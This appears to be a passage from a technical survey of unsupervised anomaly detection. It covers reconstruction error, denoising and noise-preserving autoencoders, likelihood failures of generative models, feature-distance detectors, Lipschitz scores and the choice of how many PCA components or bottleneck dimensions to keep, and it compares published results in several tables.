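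Random noise is very unlikely to land in such a blind spot. In the linear example, only 32 of 784 directions are free of error, so about 4% of the noise's squared size falls along them. An unfamiliar input is more likely to go undetected if it combines parts of normal inputs or exaggerates a way they vary. An attacker can search for such inputs.

*When Does Unsupervised Learning Succeed or Fail?* (Yamaç, Mustu and colleagues, 2026) explains the blends geometrically. Suppose normal data lie on two lines that cross. A linear autoencoder that copies both lines perfectly must also copy the whole plane that contains them, including the points between the lines. Reducing its capacity to one direction makes it copy normal points badly, which causes false alarms. Only a non-linear network can copy the two lines well and the rest of the plane badly, and ordinary training on normal data does not penalize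 it for copying the whole plane.

Good results on normal data cannot reveal a blind spot, so Bouman and Heskes recommend searching for one before deployment. A grid search is enough when the bottleneck has two numbers. For larger bottlenecks, they suggest an optimiser that adjusts the input step by step to find inputs with low error. Engineers must then judge whether each input found is a harmless slanted 1 or something the alarm should have caught.

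### Training the model to remove noise

The best-known change to the training procedure is denoising. The autoencoder receives a normal image x with noise ε added, and has to return the clean image:

minimise ‖f(x + ε) − x‖²

Here f is the whole autoencoder and the double bars denote the length of the difference. The resulting detector tends to be sensitive to noise. If a perfect denoiser receives x + ε at run time, it returns x, so all of the noise stays in the score, as in the earlier calculation for SelfOracle. In the linear example, noise added 752σ², and with a perfect denoiser it would add 784σ².

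Training an autoencoder to produce clean targets from noisy inputs has two benefits. First, the copy stays correct, whereas in an ordinary autoencoder noise may also disturb the compressed version and add further error to the copy. Second, an autoencoder with enough capacity can learn to pass its input through unchanged, anomalies included, and this no longer works when the input is noisy and the target is clean. Barker and colleagues show this pass-through failure in Skip-GANomaly, an earlier detector, which reproduced a picture of a hazelnut after training only on pictures of cables.

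In practice, training with simple noise helps little. Barker and colleagues treated nine classes as normal and the tenth as the anomaly, and averaged the AUROC over all ten choices of anomalous class. Training with Gaussian noise raised this average from 69% to 70% on MNIST but lowered it from 61% to 57% on CIFAR-10.

Barker and colleagues got much better results with noise generated by a second network. This network turns 256 random numbers into a noise pattern and learns to make the autoencoder's error as large as possible, while the autoencoder learns to make it small. The noise therefore changes as the autoencoder improves, and on MNIST it came to resemble the strokes of the digits. The average AUROC rose to 89% on MNIST and 67% on CIFAR-10. The second network increases the parameter count from 1.1 million to 9.9 million, and the measured processing time per MNIST batch rose from 2.4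 to 4.5 milliseconds.

These gains are in recognising unfamiliar subjects. Barker and colleagues did not measure false alarms on familiar subjects from a noisier camera, and the calculation above gives no reason to expect fewer. For denoising to reduce these false alarms, a builder has to subtract the expected noise from the score. Zhou and Paffenroth's robust autoencoder is designed to be robust to contaminated training data, not to run-time noise.

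### Training the model to keep noise

If noise in the input also appeared in the copy, it would cancel out of the score. Bauer and Müller (2025), in *Noise & Pattern*, train what they call a filtering autoencoder to do this. They start with a clean image x of a manufactured product and damage part of it, by pasting in pieces of photographed textures as blobs or thin curves, some opaque and some partly transparent. Call the damaged image x′. They then add the *same* Gaussian noise to the damaged input and to the clean target:

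minimise ‖f(x′ + ε) − (x + ε)‖²

The network has to repair the damage and leave the noise alone.

To see the effect on the score, let J be the Jacobian of the autoencoder, the matrix that describes how much each output value changes when each input value changes slightly. If small noise ε enters at run time, the copy changes by about Jε, and (I − J)ε remains in the difference between input and copy. The expected score therefore rises by about

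σ²‖I − J‖²,

where the double bars now denote the square root of the sum of all squared entries. For a linear autoencoder that keeps d directions, this is (D − d)σ², the result derived earlier. For a denoiser that returns the same clean image whatever the noise, J is zero and the rise is Dσ². For a network that passes small changes through unaltered, J is the identity and the rise is zero.

Bauer and Müller prove that, for small σ, adding the shared noise during training has nearly the same effect as adding the penalty σ²‖J − I‖² to the training loss. A further term, for the curvature of the network, becomes negligible as the training error approaches zero. So the training penalises almost exactly the quantity by which noise would raise the score. Adding noise to the input alone, as in denoising, instead corresponds to the penalty σ²‖J‖², which pushes J towards zero.

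A network whose Jacobian is the identity everywhere copies everything, including defects. The artificial damage prevents this because the network must change the damaged areas. The network has to distinguish damage from noise by structure, so a faint, fine-grained defect that looks like noise may be copied and go undetected. The network also adapts to the noise level used in training, so Bauer and Müller suggest varying that level to make the network less dependent on one value.

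Bauer and Müller evaluated the method on MVTec AD, a benchmark of 5,354 photographs of products and materials in 15 categories, training one network per category. The average AUROC was 99.9% for detecting images with defects and 99.4% for identifying the defective pixels. The artificial damage accounts for most of this performance. Leaving out the shared noise lowered the pixel-level AUROC by 0.01 to 1.45 percentage points, depending on the category, and made it vary more between training runs.

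Those results come from the benchmark's own photographs, without extra noise, and show that learning to keep noise slightly improves detection. The mathematics implies that the method resists run-time noise that is small and resembles the training noise, but these tests do not confirm it. The method also depends on how well the builder can imitate likely defects. Bauer and Müller's artificial damage covers only part of each image, so it does not train the network to repair an image that is misty all over. They also exclude errors such as a wrong number of parts, which reconstruction alone cannot reveal.

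Yamaç and colleagues' push-and-pull method trains the network to bring its reconstruction of a perturbed image close to the clean original, as in denoising, and also penalises it if the reconstruction is too close to the perturbed input. The required gap grows with the size of the perturbation. This is meant to close the blind spots between groups of normal data, though the guarantee covers only the neighbourhoods that the training perturbations reach. They report improvements on standard benchmarks and in a task where a detector trained only on high-quality images has to find degraded ones.

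In that task the degradation is the anomaly, so the score should rise with it. Under a novelty specification, the same training would produce false alarms, because it makes the score rise with every kind of perturbation used in training. A builder who uses push and pull only to close blind spots should therefore leave ordinary camera noise out of the perturbations, or add it to both the input and the target, as Bauer and Müller do.

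## Choosing a likelihood or a distance between features as the score

Reconstruction error can be zero at any distance from the training data, but a probability density cannot stay high arbitrarily far out because it must integrate to one over all possible inputs. The negative log-likelihood should therefore rise where data are rare. Distances between features are attractive because a network pretrained on a large collection of photographs may describe an image by its content rather than its pixel values. Both kinds of score still respond strongly to corruption, however, and a likelihood can rise when it should fall.

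### Why a washed-out image looks normal

The problem already appears in a standard Gaussian distribution over D = 3,072 values, the number in a CIFAR-10 photograph (32 by 32 pixels in three colours). Each value is independent, with mean zero and variance one. The log-density of an input x is

log p(x) = −(D/2) log 2π − ‖x‖²/2,

so it depends only on the squared length of x. For normal inputs the squared length averages 3,072, and the log-density has a standard deviation of √(D/2), about 39 nats (the unit of natural logarithms).

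Noise of variance 0.1 adds 307 to the average squared length and lowers the log-density by about 154 nats, nearly four times its natural spread. A threshold that passes 99% of clean inputs would flag about 92% of the noisy ones. Halving the contrast, which here means halving every value, divides the squared length by four and raises the log-density by about 1,150 nats, so the washed-out image scores as more normal than any real one. The density is highest when every value is zero, which gives a featureless average image, but the distribution practically never produces anything like it. There is so little volume near the centre that almost all normal inputs lie at a distance of about √D, or 55, from it.

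Real generative models behave similarly. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained Glow on CIFAR-10. Glow is a flow, an invertible network that maps images to Gaussian noise and computes each image's density exactly. They measured likelihood in bits per value, the negative base-2 logarithm of the likelihood divided by D, the number of values in the image, so fewer bits mean a likelier image. CIFAR-10's own test photographs of animals and vehicles scored 3.46 bits. Photographs of house numbers from SVHN, which were not in the training data, scored only 2.39, or about 3,300 bits fewer over a whole image. Single-colour images scored 0.59.

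Two other types of generative model, a variational autoencoder and a PixelCNN (which predicts an image pixel by pixel), also assigned higher likelihoods to the house numbers than to CIFAR-10. Averaging the likelihoods of five separately trained Glow models barely changed the result. However, a Glow model trained on house numbers did not assign higher likelihoods to CIFAR-10.

Nalisnick and colleagues explain the direction by approximating the log-density around the average image. If the normal images n and the foreign images q have the same average, then

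E_q[log p] − E_n[log p] ≈ ½ Tr[H(Σ_q − Σ_n)],

where E denotes an average over a collection, Σ is its covariance matrix, H contains the second derivatives of log p, and Tr adds up the diagonal entries. In the Gaussian example H is minus the identity, and the formula gives exactly the rise of 1,152 nats for halved contrast. The averages of the two photograph collections are similar, but the pixel values of SVHN have 11% to 21% less variance, depending on the colour. For a simplified version of Glow, this is enough to predict a higher likelihood for SVHN whatever the trained weights. When Nalisnick and colleagues moved pixel values towards mid-grey, the likelihood of both collections rose, as the explanation predicts.

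### Variance or complexity

Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, propose that an image's likelihood depends on how much information it contains. They estimated this information by counting the bits in each image after lossless compression. Across twelve datasets, the correlation between compressed size and log-likelihood was below −0.9 for models trained on CIFAR-10. According to them, this correlation is strong enough that compressed size alone would detect out-of-distribution images about as accurately as the likelihood does.

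In a controlled test, they also averaged random noise images over blocks of 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 pixels a side, enlarged the results to the original size, and found that the likelihood rose with each increase in block size. This test does not separate the complexity and variance explanations, because averaging a block of k by k independent pixels makes the image less complex and also divides the pixel variance by k², so both explanations predict the rise.

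Handwritten digits are better evidence for the complexity explanation. A model trained on CIFAR-10 gives them a very high likelihood. The variance argument does not apply here because it assumes equal averages, and the digits are mostly black, so their average pixel value is far from that of CIFAR-10. The two explanations have much the same consequence for an alarm. Haze and blur can make an image look more normal because they remove contrast and detail, while noise makes it look less normal by adding detail that no model can predict.

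*Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2023) reports that image complexity also strongly affects the likelihoods of diffusion models, a newer type of generative model that makes images by removing noise in many small steps. *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists* (2024) reports that a search for the images with the highest density under such models found blurry pictures and cartoons, although the training data contained no cartoons.

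### Repairing the likelihood

If a likelihood can be suspiciously high, the alarm can go off on both sides. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, test whether the average negative log-likelihood of M inputs is close to its expected value H(p), the entropy of the model:

|(1/M) Σ −log p(xₘ) − H(p)|.

In the Gaussian example, this test easily detects halved contrast. Averaging over M independent inputs shrinks the spread from 39 to 39/√M nats, which makes small shifts detectable. However, successive camera frames are not independent, and an average can hide one strange frame. *Likelihood Training of Cascaded Diffusion Models via Hierarchical Volume-preserving Maps* (2025) applies the test with M = 1, the hardest case, and reports significant gains in detecting house numbers and constant images.

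The two-sided test still gives false alarms for noise, and under a novelty specification its new alarms for haze are also false. Noise and haze can also cancel out, as they can with reconstruction error. Noise of variance 0.1 together with a 5% loss of contrast turns a standard Gaussian back into a standard Gaussian, so no test could detect the fault in this case. Real images have structure that noise disturbs, but a test based only on the total likelihood discards most of it.

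Serrà and colleagues instead subtract the compressed size L(x), also in bits per value:

S(x) = −log₂ p(x)/D − L(x).

This score compares the trained model with a general-purpose one, the lossless compressor, which implicitly assigns each image x the probability 2 to the power −D·L(x). Both models give a plain foreign image a high probability, so its plainness no longer makes it look normal. For Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the AUROC rose from 8% to 95% for detecting house numbers and from 0.1% to 100% for handwritten digits.

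The gains were smaller for collections that resemble CIFAR-10. With Glow, the AUROC for CIFAR-100, a set of similar photographs in other classes, rose from 58% to 74%. But Serrà and colleagues compared images from other collections with the *training* images, and unseen CIFAR-10 photographs scored 62% on the same comparison, so part of the 74% reflects only that the images were new to the model. With PixelCNN++, the CIFAR-100 figure was 54%. Their twelve collections include pure random noise, which S detects perfectly, but no noisy copies of familiar photographs. Noise lowers the likelihood the model assigns to an image and makes the image harder to compress, so some of its effect on S should cancel, though how much is unknown.

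### What a perfect density would still leave open

One might hope that better generative models will eventually make these repairs unnecessary. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, argue that they will not. Suppose f re-encodes every input reversibly, so that no information is lost. The density of the re-encoded input is

p_f(f(x)) = p(x) / |det ∂f/∂x|,

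where the determinant measures how much f stretches space around x. Re-encoding can therefore change which of two inputs has the higher density, although the inputs are the same.

For example, suppose that a pixel's brightness x lies between 0 and 1 and has density 2x, so a bright pixel at 0.8 has four times the density of a dark one at 0.2. If the camera records x² instead, every brightness has density 1. If it records x⁴, the dark pixel has a density of 12.5 and the bright one only 0.78. A detector that flags low densities would score the dark pixel as more anomalous with x, both pixels as equally anomalous with x², and the bright pixel as more anomalous with x⁴.

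Le Lan and Dinh show that, under weak assumptions, a suitable encoding makes the density of any distribution flat. A density threshold then cannot distinguish between inputs, and the typicality test accepts every input. They conclude that density-based detection depends on unstated assumptions about the representation. They propose the principle that, with unlimited data and model capacity, a detector's result should not depend on a reversible change of encoding.

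A deployed camera has one encoding, so the others may be irrelevant, and a density in a well-chosen representation may work in practice. But nobody designed the usual pixel encoding so that density would measure how normal a scene is, and the experiments with house numbers suggest that it does not. A ratio of two densities does not depend on the encoding, because the determinant from a change of encoding appears in both and cancels. The builder then has to choose the second density, which amounts to saying what anomalies are expected to look like. Le Lan and Dinh likewise recommend stating such prior knowledge openly.

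### Measuring distance between features

A pretrained network offers one form of prior knowledge because its features already reflect distinctions that were useful on other images. A *nearest-neighbour* detector can compare images patch by patch, measuring the distance between each new patch's features and those of the closest stored normal patch. PatchCore, a widely used detector for industrial inspection, works this way.

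A *teacher-student* detector replaces the store with a second network. The pretrained teacher stays fixed, and the student learns to predict the teacher's features on normal images only. The student has not trained on scratches or cracks, so it should predict the teacher's features poorly there. The score is the size of the residual, which is the difference between the two feature lists.

The risk is that corruption also moves features away from their stored or predicted values. Tests by Lee and colleagues at the highest corruption severity show how much this affects individual scores. The table gives the average AUROC for two sets of familiar images.

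| Score | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, corrupted | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 76% | 38% | 81% | 65% |
| Mahalanobis distance, one layer | 81% | 26% | 70% | 59% |
| Largest class probability | 87% | 73% | 75% | 62% |

On ImageNet, the two distances usually scored corrupted novel images as *more* normal than corrupted familiar ones, while corruption degraded the simple score from the classifier's output much less. On CIFAR-100, the distances were about as robust as the output score. The CIFAR-100 classifier was trained on deliberately distorted images, which may have made its features more stable. This is a reason to test the feature network and the score together.

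Lee and colleagues propose replacing the stored training features with features from the current stream. Their detector, DART, keeps one running average for inputs it classes as familiar and another for those it classes as novel, and scores each input by its relative distance to the two. Its average AUROC on corrupted ImageNet was 89%. In the main tests, half of every batch was novel, a higher share than most alarms would encounter. Lee and colleagues report that tracking stays reliable with 1% novel inputs once the two averages have had a stable start. If a stream contains no anomalies, DART cannot form the second average.

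### Subtracting the effect of lighting and background

Another approach keeps the normal training features but removes the directions in which recording conditions shift them. *NFAD* (Cao, Nghiem and colleagues, 2026) does this for factory inspection with a teacher-student detector. The teacher is a vision transformer, a network that splits an image into patches and relates them to one another. It represents each patch as 768 numbers.

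To find the directions, Cao and colleagues alter normal training images without changing the object. They change brightness, contrast, colour temperature and shading, or refill the background with plain colours or random noise. For each patch they subtract the teacher's features for the original from those for the altered copy. The object is the same in both, so what remains is mostly the effect of the alteration. They then find the 16 directions along which these differences are largest for the lighting changes, and another 16 for the background changes. Together these 32 directions span the *nuisance subspace*. If the columns of V are these directions, made perpendicular and of length one, the filtered residual is

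r′ = r − VVᵀr.

No step requires a picture of a defect or an image from the new conditions, and the detector needs no retraining.

Lighting and defects move features in overlapping directions, so removing the nuisance directions also removes a large part of what marks a defect. Cao and colleagues measured how much of a residual's squared length (its "energy") lies in the nuisance subspace. On vision transformers, this 32-dimensional subspace held 37–48% of the energy of defective patches and 32–44% of that of normal ones, whereas a random subspace of the same size would hold about 4% (32/768). On an older convolutional network, the nuisance subspace held 18.5% of both, against a chance level of 5%. Cao and colleagues also subtracted the average normal residual from the average defect residual, which cancels what the two have in common. On the vision transformers, 49–66% of that difference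 lay in the nuisance subspace.

Even so, projection helps to decide whether a whole image contains a defect. It shrinks the residuals of normal and defective patches by similar proportions, so defects still stand out from their surroundings. In images taken under the training conditions, defect residuals were 2.11 times as large as normal ones before projection and 2.01 times afterwards. Projection does change how images compare with one another. The next table shows the typical size of normal residuals on AeBAD-S, a set of photographs of aero-engine blades under changed recording conditions. It also shows their excess over the unshifted images, calculated from those sizes.

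| Condition | Before projection | Excess | After projection | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 0.426 | – | 0.331 | – |
| New background | 0.526 | 23% | 0.364 | 10% |
| New lighting | 0.511 | 20% | 0.383 | 16% |
| New viewpoint | 0.467 | 10% | 0.363 | 10% |

A single threshold for all images works better when intact blades get similar scores in every condition. Projection more than halves the excess in these scores for new backgrounds and reduces it somewhat for new lighting, but does not reduce it for new viewpoints, which the altered copies did not simulate. Image-level AUROC on AeBAD-S rose from 86.7% to 91.0%, but was only 86.0% on images from new viewpoints.

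Full projection removes too much for marking defective pixels. Cao and colleagues therefore remove only the nuisance directions that tend to vary across a whole image at once, and remove less of them when the residual is concentrated in a small area. Doubling the number of directions raised the whole-image AUROC slightly, to 91.4%, but made the maps of defective areas less accurate.

They also corrupted the test images of VisA, a benchmark with twelve kinds of object, including circuit boards and candles. They measured AUROC for whole images, which was 98.8% on clean images with or without projection.

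| Severity | Contrast, without | Contrast, with | Gaussian noise, without | Gaussian noise, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91.9% | 95.5% | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| 2 | 85.1% | 91.0% | 89.4% | 92.4% |
| 3 | 71.0% | 75.6% | 80.6% | 85.1% |

At the strongest noise, projection recovers about a quarter of the AUROC lost to the noise. Cao and colleagues count noise as a corruption the method was not prepared for, although one of their background fills was random noise. The AUROC also compares corrupted defects with equally corrupted normal objects, so it does not give the false alarm rate at a threshold set on clean images, which factory staff would notice first.

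The projection does not transfer reliably to other detectors. It helped two that also score a reconstruction of features, raising RD4AD's AUROC from 81.1% to 82.8% and ReContrast's from 76.3% to 77.5%. PatchCore's AUROC rose from 68.5% to 70.0% with 16 directions per family but fell to 67.7% with 64, and its defect maps generally deteriorated as the projection removed more directions. GLASS, which trains on artificial defects, gained a little and then lost more than it had gained. UniAD's AUROC fell from 56.0% to 51.9%. Cao and colleagues attribute this drop to UniAD's joint training on many kinds of object, which leaves no nuisance subspace specific to any one kind. That explanation is hard to reconcile with the test, since AeBAD-S contains only one kind of object.

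The list of alterations also specifies which changes the score should ignore. If it includes colour temperature and shading, the projection will weaken the evidence for a blade discoloured by heat as well as for a yellowish lamp. If the score is meant to warn of the guarded model's errors, the projection could suppress a useful warning, because the model may fail in exactly the lighting that the projection hides. A builder should test the projection on the defects that most resemble the chosen alterations.

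### Limiting how far noise can move the score

None of these methods guarantees how much a given amount of noise can change the score. A 1-Lipschitz score s does. For any input x and any perturbation δ,

|s(x + δ) − s(x)| ≤ ‖δ‖,

so the score cannot change by more than the length of the perturbation. The distance to the nearest stored example has this property, by the triangle inequality, if the builder measures it between raw images. Measured between features, it changes by at most the distance the *features* move, and an ordinary network can turn a small change in pixels into a large change in features.

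Béthune, Novello and colleagues (2023), in *Robust One-Class Classification with Signed Distance Function using 1-Lipschitz Neural Networks*, train a network that cannot push two inputs further apart, because its layers use matrices that preserve lengths and an activation that only sorts values. The network learns to separate normal examples from artificial ones, which start as random points and move towards the current boundary of the normal region during training. With a suitable loss function, the output approximates the signed distance to that boundary, positive inside and negative outside, so reversing its sign gives an anomaly score.

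The guarantee lets one calculate a lower limit for the AUROC under every perturbation up to length ε, without trying any of them. In the worst case, each normal score rises by ε and each anomalous score falls by ε, so the calculation moves the two groups 2ε towards each other. Béthune and colleagues trained on one class at a time and treated the other nine as anomalies. On MNIST, the average AUROC was 95.5% on unaltered images and at least 78.4% for perturbations of length up to 0.14. At 0.28, the largest length they report, the lower limit was 57.5%.

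Ordinary noise is much longer than that. Independent noise with standard deviation σ on each of D values has a length of about σ√D. For σ = 0.05 on a 32 by 32 colour image, this is 2.8, ten times the largest length in their results. That largest length, 0.28, corresponds to σ = 0.005, or 1.3 grey levels out of 255. Haze can move an image even further. From the variances that Nalisnick and colleagues measured, a CIFAR-10 image typically lies about 14 from the average image, so halving its contrast moves it by about 7.

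The limit covers the worst possible perturbation of a given length, and random noise is usually much milder. If the score is nearly linear around an input, noise changes it by only about σ, here 0.05, because very little of the noise points in any one direction. But noise can change an accurate distance score by nearly the full limit. Suppose the normal images have 784 pixel values and lie exactly in the 32 directions kept in the earlier linear example. Noise of 0.05 then moves an image about 0.05√752 = 1.37 away from them along the other 752 directions, close to the limit of 0.05√784 = 1.40. We cannot tell from the guarantee alone which case applies.

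Being 1-Lipschitz also doesn't guarantee that a score detects anomalies, since a score that gives every input the same number is 1-Lipschitz. On CIFAR-10, the network reached an average AUROC of only 57.4% before any perturbation, compared with 64.8% for Deep SVDD, a one-class network without the constraint. When trained on cats and tested on dogs, it barely exceeded 55%. Béthune and colleagues point to the known weakness of straight-line distance between pixels as a measure of how different two pictures are.

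The guarantee is most useful against an attacker, who can search for the worst perturbation, and on simple data where normal inputs score far below the threshold. In the paper's attack experiments, the constrained network kept much more of its AUROC than Deep SVDD. For sensor noise, a builder can check how useful the guarantee is by counting the clean normal inputs whose scores lie more than σ√D below the threshold. Noise of length σ√D cannot make any of these inputs raise a false alarm, whatever its pattern. For the rest, the builder has to measure the false alarm rate by testing with real noise.

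## Choosing how far to compress the data

A reconstruction-based score depends on how much of the input the model can keep. The builder sets this by choosing how many directions, called components, to keep in principal component analysis, or the bottleneck dimension in an autoencoder. Tighter compression can hide anomalies even though less of the input gets through, because the ordinary variation that the model discards adds to the score and raises the alarm threshold.

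### Two anomalies and a noisy sensor

Suppose a normal input consists of six independent Gaussian values with mean zero and variances 9, 4, 1, 0.04, 0.04 and 0.04. The model keeps the d values with the largest variances, and the score is the sum of the squares of the others. For each d, the builder sets the threshold so that 1% of clean normal inputs raise the alarm.

In one anomaly, the third value is 3, which is three standard deviations from its mean. In another, the fifth value is 1, which is five standard deviations from its mean. In both, all other values vary as usual. The last column of the table shows the effect of adding noise of variance 0.04 to every value of a normal input.

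| Components kept | Threshold | Detects 3 in the third value | Detects 1 in the fifth value | False alarms under noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28 | 3% | 1% | 1.1% |
| 2 | 6.8 | 100% | 2% | 1.2% |
| 3 | 0.45 | 1% | 100% | 13% |

With two components, ordinary variation in the third value dominates the score and raises the threshold to 6.8. An unusual third value adds 9 to the score, which always puts it above the threshold, but an unusual fifth value adds only 1 and is hidden by the ordinary variation. With three components, the model reproduces the third value exactly, so that value doesn't affect the score, however large it becomes. Only the three values that vary little still contribute, so the threshold falls to 0.45 and a fifth value of 1 always pushes the score above it. However, the noise doubles the variance of everything left in the score. With one component, variation in the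 second value hides both anomalies.

The detector with two components tolerates a noise variance of about 0.14 before its false alarm rate doubles, whereas the one with three tolerates only about 0.006. But the same noise causes fewer false alarms with four components (10% of inputs) and five (7%) than with three. The values left in the score now all have the same variance, so keeping another as a component removes its noise from the score without lowering the variance of the rest. However, the detector cannot detect anomalies in the values it keeps. Because the last three variances are equal, chance differences in the training sample would determine which of those values the model keeps, and therefore whether it can still detect an unusual fifth value.

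### Component counts in network monitoring

Network operators have used principal component analysis to find attacks and faults in internet traffic. In *Sensitivity of PCA for Traffic Anomaly Detection*, Ringberg, Soule and colleagues (2007) examined a week of traffic from two research networks, Abilene in the United States and Geant in Europe. They measured how evenly the traffic was spread over source addresses, destination addresses and ports in each 5- or 15-minute interval. A sudden rush of visitors to one website, for instance, concentrates the traffic on a single destination. The first few components are supposed to capture the network's daily and weekly patterns, and the method raises an alarm when the remaining variation is large.

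They then inspected a large share of the alarms by hand and judged an alarm false if the measurements around it seemed to fluctuate at random, or if it came from a part of the network that carried very little traffic. When Geant's traffic was grouped by the router where it entered, the percentage of false positives ranged from 3.1% to 15.8% as they varied the number of components between two and six. When the traffic was grouped by input link, the percentage rose from 9.2% with six components to 31.6% with eight. These percentages appear to be shares of the alarms, not of the normal inputs, so they cannot be compared directly with the 1% and 13% in the example. Ringberg and colleagues also could not count missed anomalies, and a setting with few false alarms may simply detect fewer anomalies.

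They found no reliable rule for choosing the number of components. One rule is to plot the variance of each component and stop where the curve flattens. This usually came within one or two components of the best value, which isn't close enough when one component can matter so much. Another rule is to keep components until one deviates from its mean by more than three standard deviations. For Geant's routers, this gave two components instead of three, which tripled the percentage of false positives, and for Abilene's routers it gave none. A rule based on explained variance, the share of the total variance that the kept components capture, was no more reliable. For Abilene's input links, reaching 90% would have taken at least 95 components, although the curve flattened somewhere between two and six.

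In reply, Camacho, Pérez-Villegas and colleagues, in *PCA-based Multivariate Statistical Network Monitoring for Anomaly Detection*, blame the way network researchers had applied the method. Engineers who monitor industrial plants had used principal component analysis for decades, and they watch the kept components as well as the remainder. For the kept components they use a second score, which is the sum of the squared values, each divided by its normal variance. Camacho and colleagues also recommend keeping few components when there are many variables. A model with too many components fits chance patterns in its calibration data, so the remainder is larger on new data and causes false alarms. To correct for this, they readjust the threshold using normal observations that were left out of the fitting.

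The second score removes the worst blind spot in the six-value example. If the builder keeps three components and allows each score a false alarm rate of 0.5%, a third value of 4 always raises the alarm, but a value of 3 does so only about 15% of the time. The same two scores still give false alarms on about 10% of noisy normal inputs. Readjusting the threshold can't prevent this, because in the example it is already exactly right for clean data at every d. The reply of Camacho and colleagues is therefore convincing about false alarms on clean data from an unchanged network, but the number of components still matters.

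Researchers who modelled a company's network traffic concede that choosing how many components to keep is still an open problem. In one case study, they described each minute of traffic by 112 variables from firewall and intrusion detector logs. Common rules suggested one component for the centred data, and either nine or about sixteen after they rescaled every variable to the same variance. Some of the highest-scoring minutes were the same for every model, but others changed with the number of components or the scaling.

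### Bottlenecks for medical images

The same trade-off appears in non-linear autoencoders. Cai, Chen and Cheng (2024), in *Rethinking Autoencoders for Medical Anomaly Detection from A Theoretical Perspective*, trained autoencoders only on healthy images, shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels, and varied the bottleneck from 128 numbers down to one. Two of their four datasets contain chest X-rays, where the anomalies are cloudy areas in the lung (RSNA) or 14 kinds of finding (VinDr-CXR). The other two contain brain-scan slices, some with tumours. The table shows the AUROC for whole images.

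| Bottleneck dimension | Chest, RSNA | Chest, VinDr-CXR | Brain Tumor | Brain, BraTS2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 60.5% | 48.6% | 86.5% | 80.5% |
| 32 | 62.8% | 52.5% | 87.1% | 82.1% |
| 16 | 67.5% | 56.4% | 85.9% | 82.6% |
| 8 | 69.4% | 57.4% | 84.1% | 81.0% |
| 4 | 72.9% | 61.3% | 70.8% | 79.4% |
| 1 | 66.5% | 59.4% | 36.6% | 72.8% |

On chest X-rays, reducing the bottleneck from 128 numbers to four raised the AUROC by more than 12 percentage points. On the Brain Tumor set, four numbers were far too few, and with only one the detector usually scored tumour images as more normal than healthy ones. Using the best X-ray setting on these scans would lower the AUROC by about 16 points.

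Cai and colleagues explain the pattern with information theory. They argue that an ideal bottleneck keeps all the information in healthy images and none specific to lesions, and that brain scans need a larger bottleneck because healthy slices differ more from one another than healthy X-rays do. This is plausible, but it implies that the best size depends only on the normal data. The six-value example conflicts with this, because one anomaly requires two components and the other three, even though the normal data are the same. The conflict doesn't arise in the theory because it assumes that the autoencoder can reproduce normal images completely, which no narrow bottleneck can do if the images contain noise.

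Their own results also suggest that the best bottleneck size depends on the task. On BraTS2021, reducing the bottleneck from 16 numbers to one lowered the AUROC for whole images by about 10 points but did not make the autoencoder worse at marking tumour pixels. Pixel-level average precision was 33.2% with 16 numbers and 35.9% with one, a difference smaller than the variation between training runs.

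Cai and colleagues also try to prove that a small enough bottleneck stops an autoencoder from copying its input unchanged. Let D be the width of the layers on either side of the bottleneck, 1,024 in their network, and let W₁ and W₂ be the matrices that lead into the bottleneck and out of it. To copy everything, the network would need

W₁W₂ = I,

where I is the D by D identity matrix. This amounts to D² equations, while the two matrices contain only 2Dd adjustable numbers. They conclude that copying is impossible if d is less than D/2.

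The conclusion is true, but D/2 has no special significance, because exact copying is impossible for every d below D. The product W₁W₂ has rank at most d, since everything passes through d numbers, while the identity has rank D. Counting equations does not prove the impossibility, because the unknowns multiply one another, and such a system can have solutions even when the equations outnumber the unknowns. The rank argument assumes a linear network, but the tested network applied ReLU units at the bottleneck. Exact copying is still impossible, because a theorem of topology shows that no continuous function can map a D-dimensional region to fewer than D numbers without giving some different inputs the same output.

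Neither argument helps much with anomaly detection, because a network that can't copy every input can still copy anomalies. The model with three components in the six-value example cannot reproduce all inputs, but it reproduces an unusual third value perfectly. Cai and colleagues themselves observe that networks with d below D/2 reconstruct some lesions. A bottleneck below D/2, or below D, is therefore not evidence that anomalies will get high scores.

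They chose the best sizes in their table by looking at results on labelled anomalies, so the results at those sizes are also optimistic. With its best size on each dataset, the plain autoencoder beat three more elaborate designs at classifying whole images, but those designs all had a bottleneck of 16 numbers. When the plain autoencoder had the same bottleneck, one of those designs did better on both sets of chest X-rays.

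### When a wide bottleneck does no harm

Some studies report good results with wide bottlenecks, or with none. In *Do autoencoders need a bottleneck for anomaly detection?*, Yong and Brintrup (2022) removed the bottleneck in two ways, by making the compressed version at least as large as the input and by adding skip connections, which carry information from the encoder to the decoder around the bottleneck. Either change could let a network pass anomalies through unchanged, as Skip-GANomaly did with the hazelnut.

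On average, however, removing the bottleneck improved detection. Across images, tables of numbers and industrial sensor data, autoencoders with a bottleneck reached an average AUROC of 82.5%. Widening the bottleneck alone raised it to 83.5%, skip connections alone to 86.6%, and both together to 86.7%. Most of the gain came from the skip connections, but the effect varied between datasets. With CIFAR photographs as normal data and house numbers as anomalies, the pairing on which the likelihood models failed, the best AUROC rose from 69.6% with a bottleneck to 84.9% without one. But for an ordinary autoencoder trained on pictures of clothing and tested on handwritten digits, AUROC fell from 98.6% to 91.2% with skip connections, and to 85.8% with both skip connections and a wide bottleneck.

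Yong and Brintrup suggest that the non-linear units and the training procedure make an autoencoder less likely to simply copy its input. They also cite earlier work in which large autoencoders reproduced the closest training example instead of the input, which would give an anomaly a high reconstruction error. They offer no proof, and they accept that copying may be easy to learn on some datasets.

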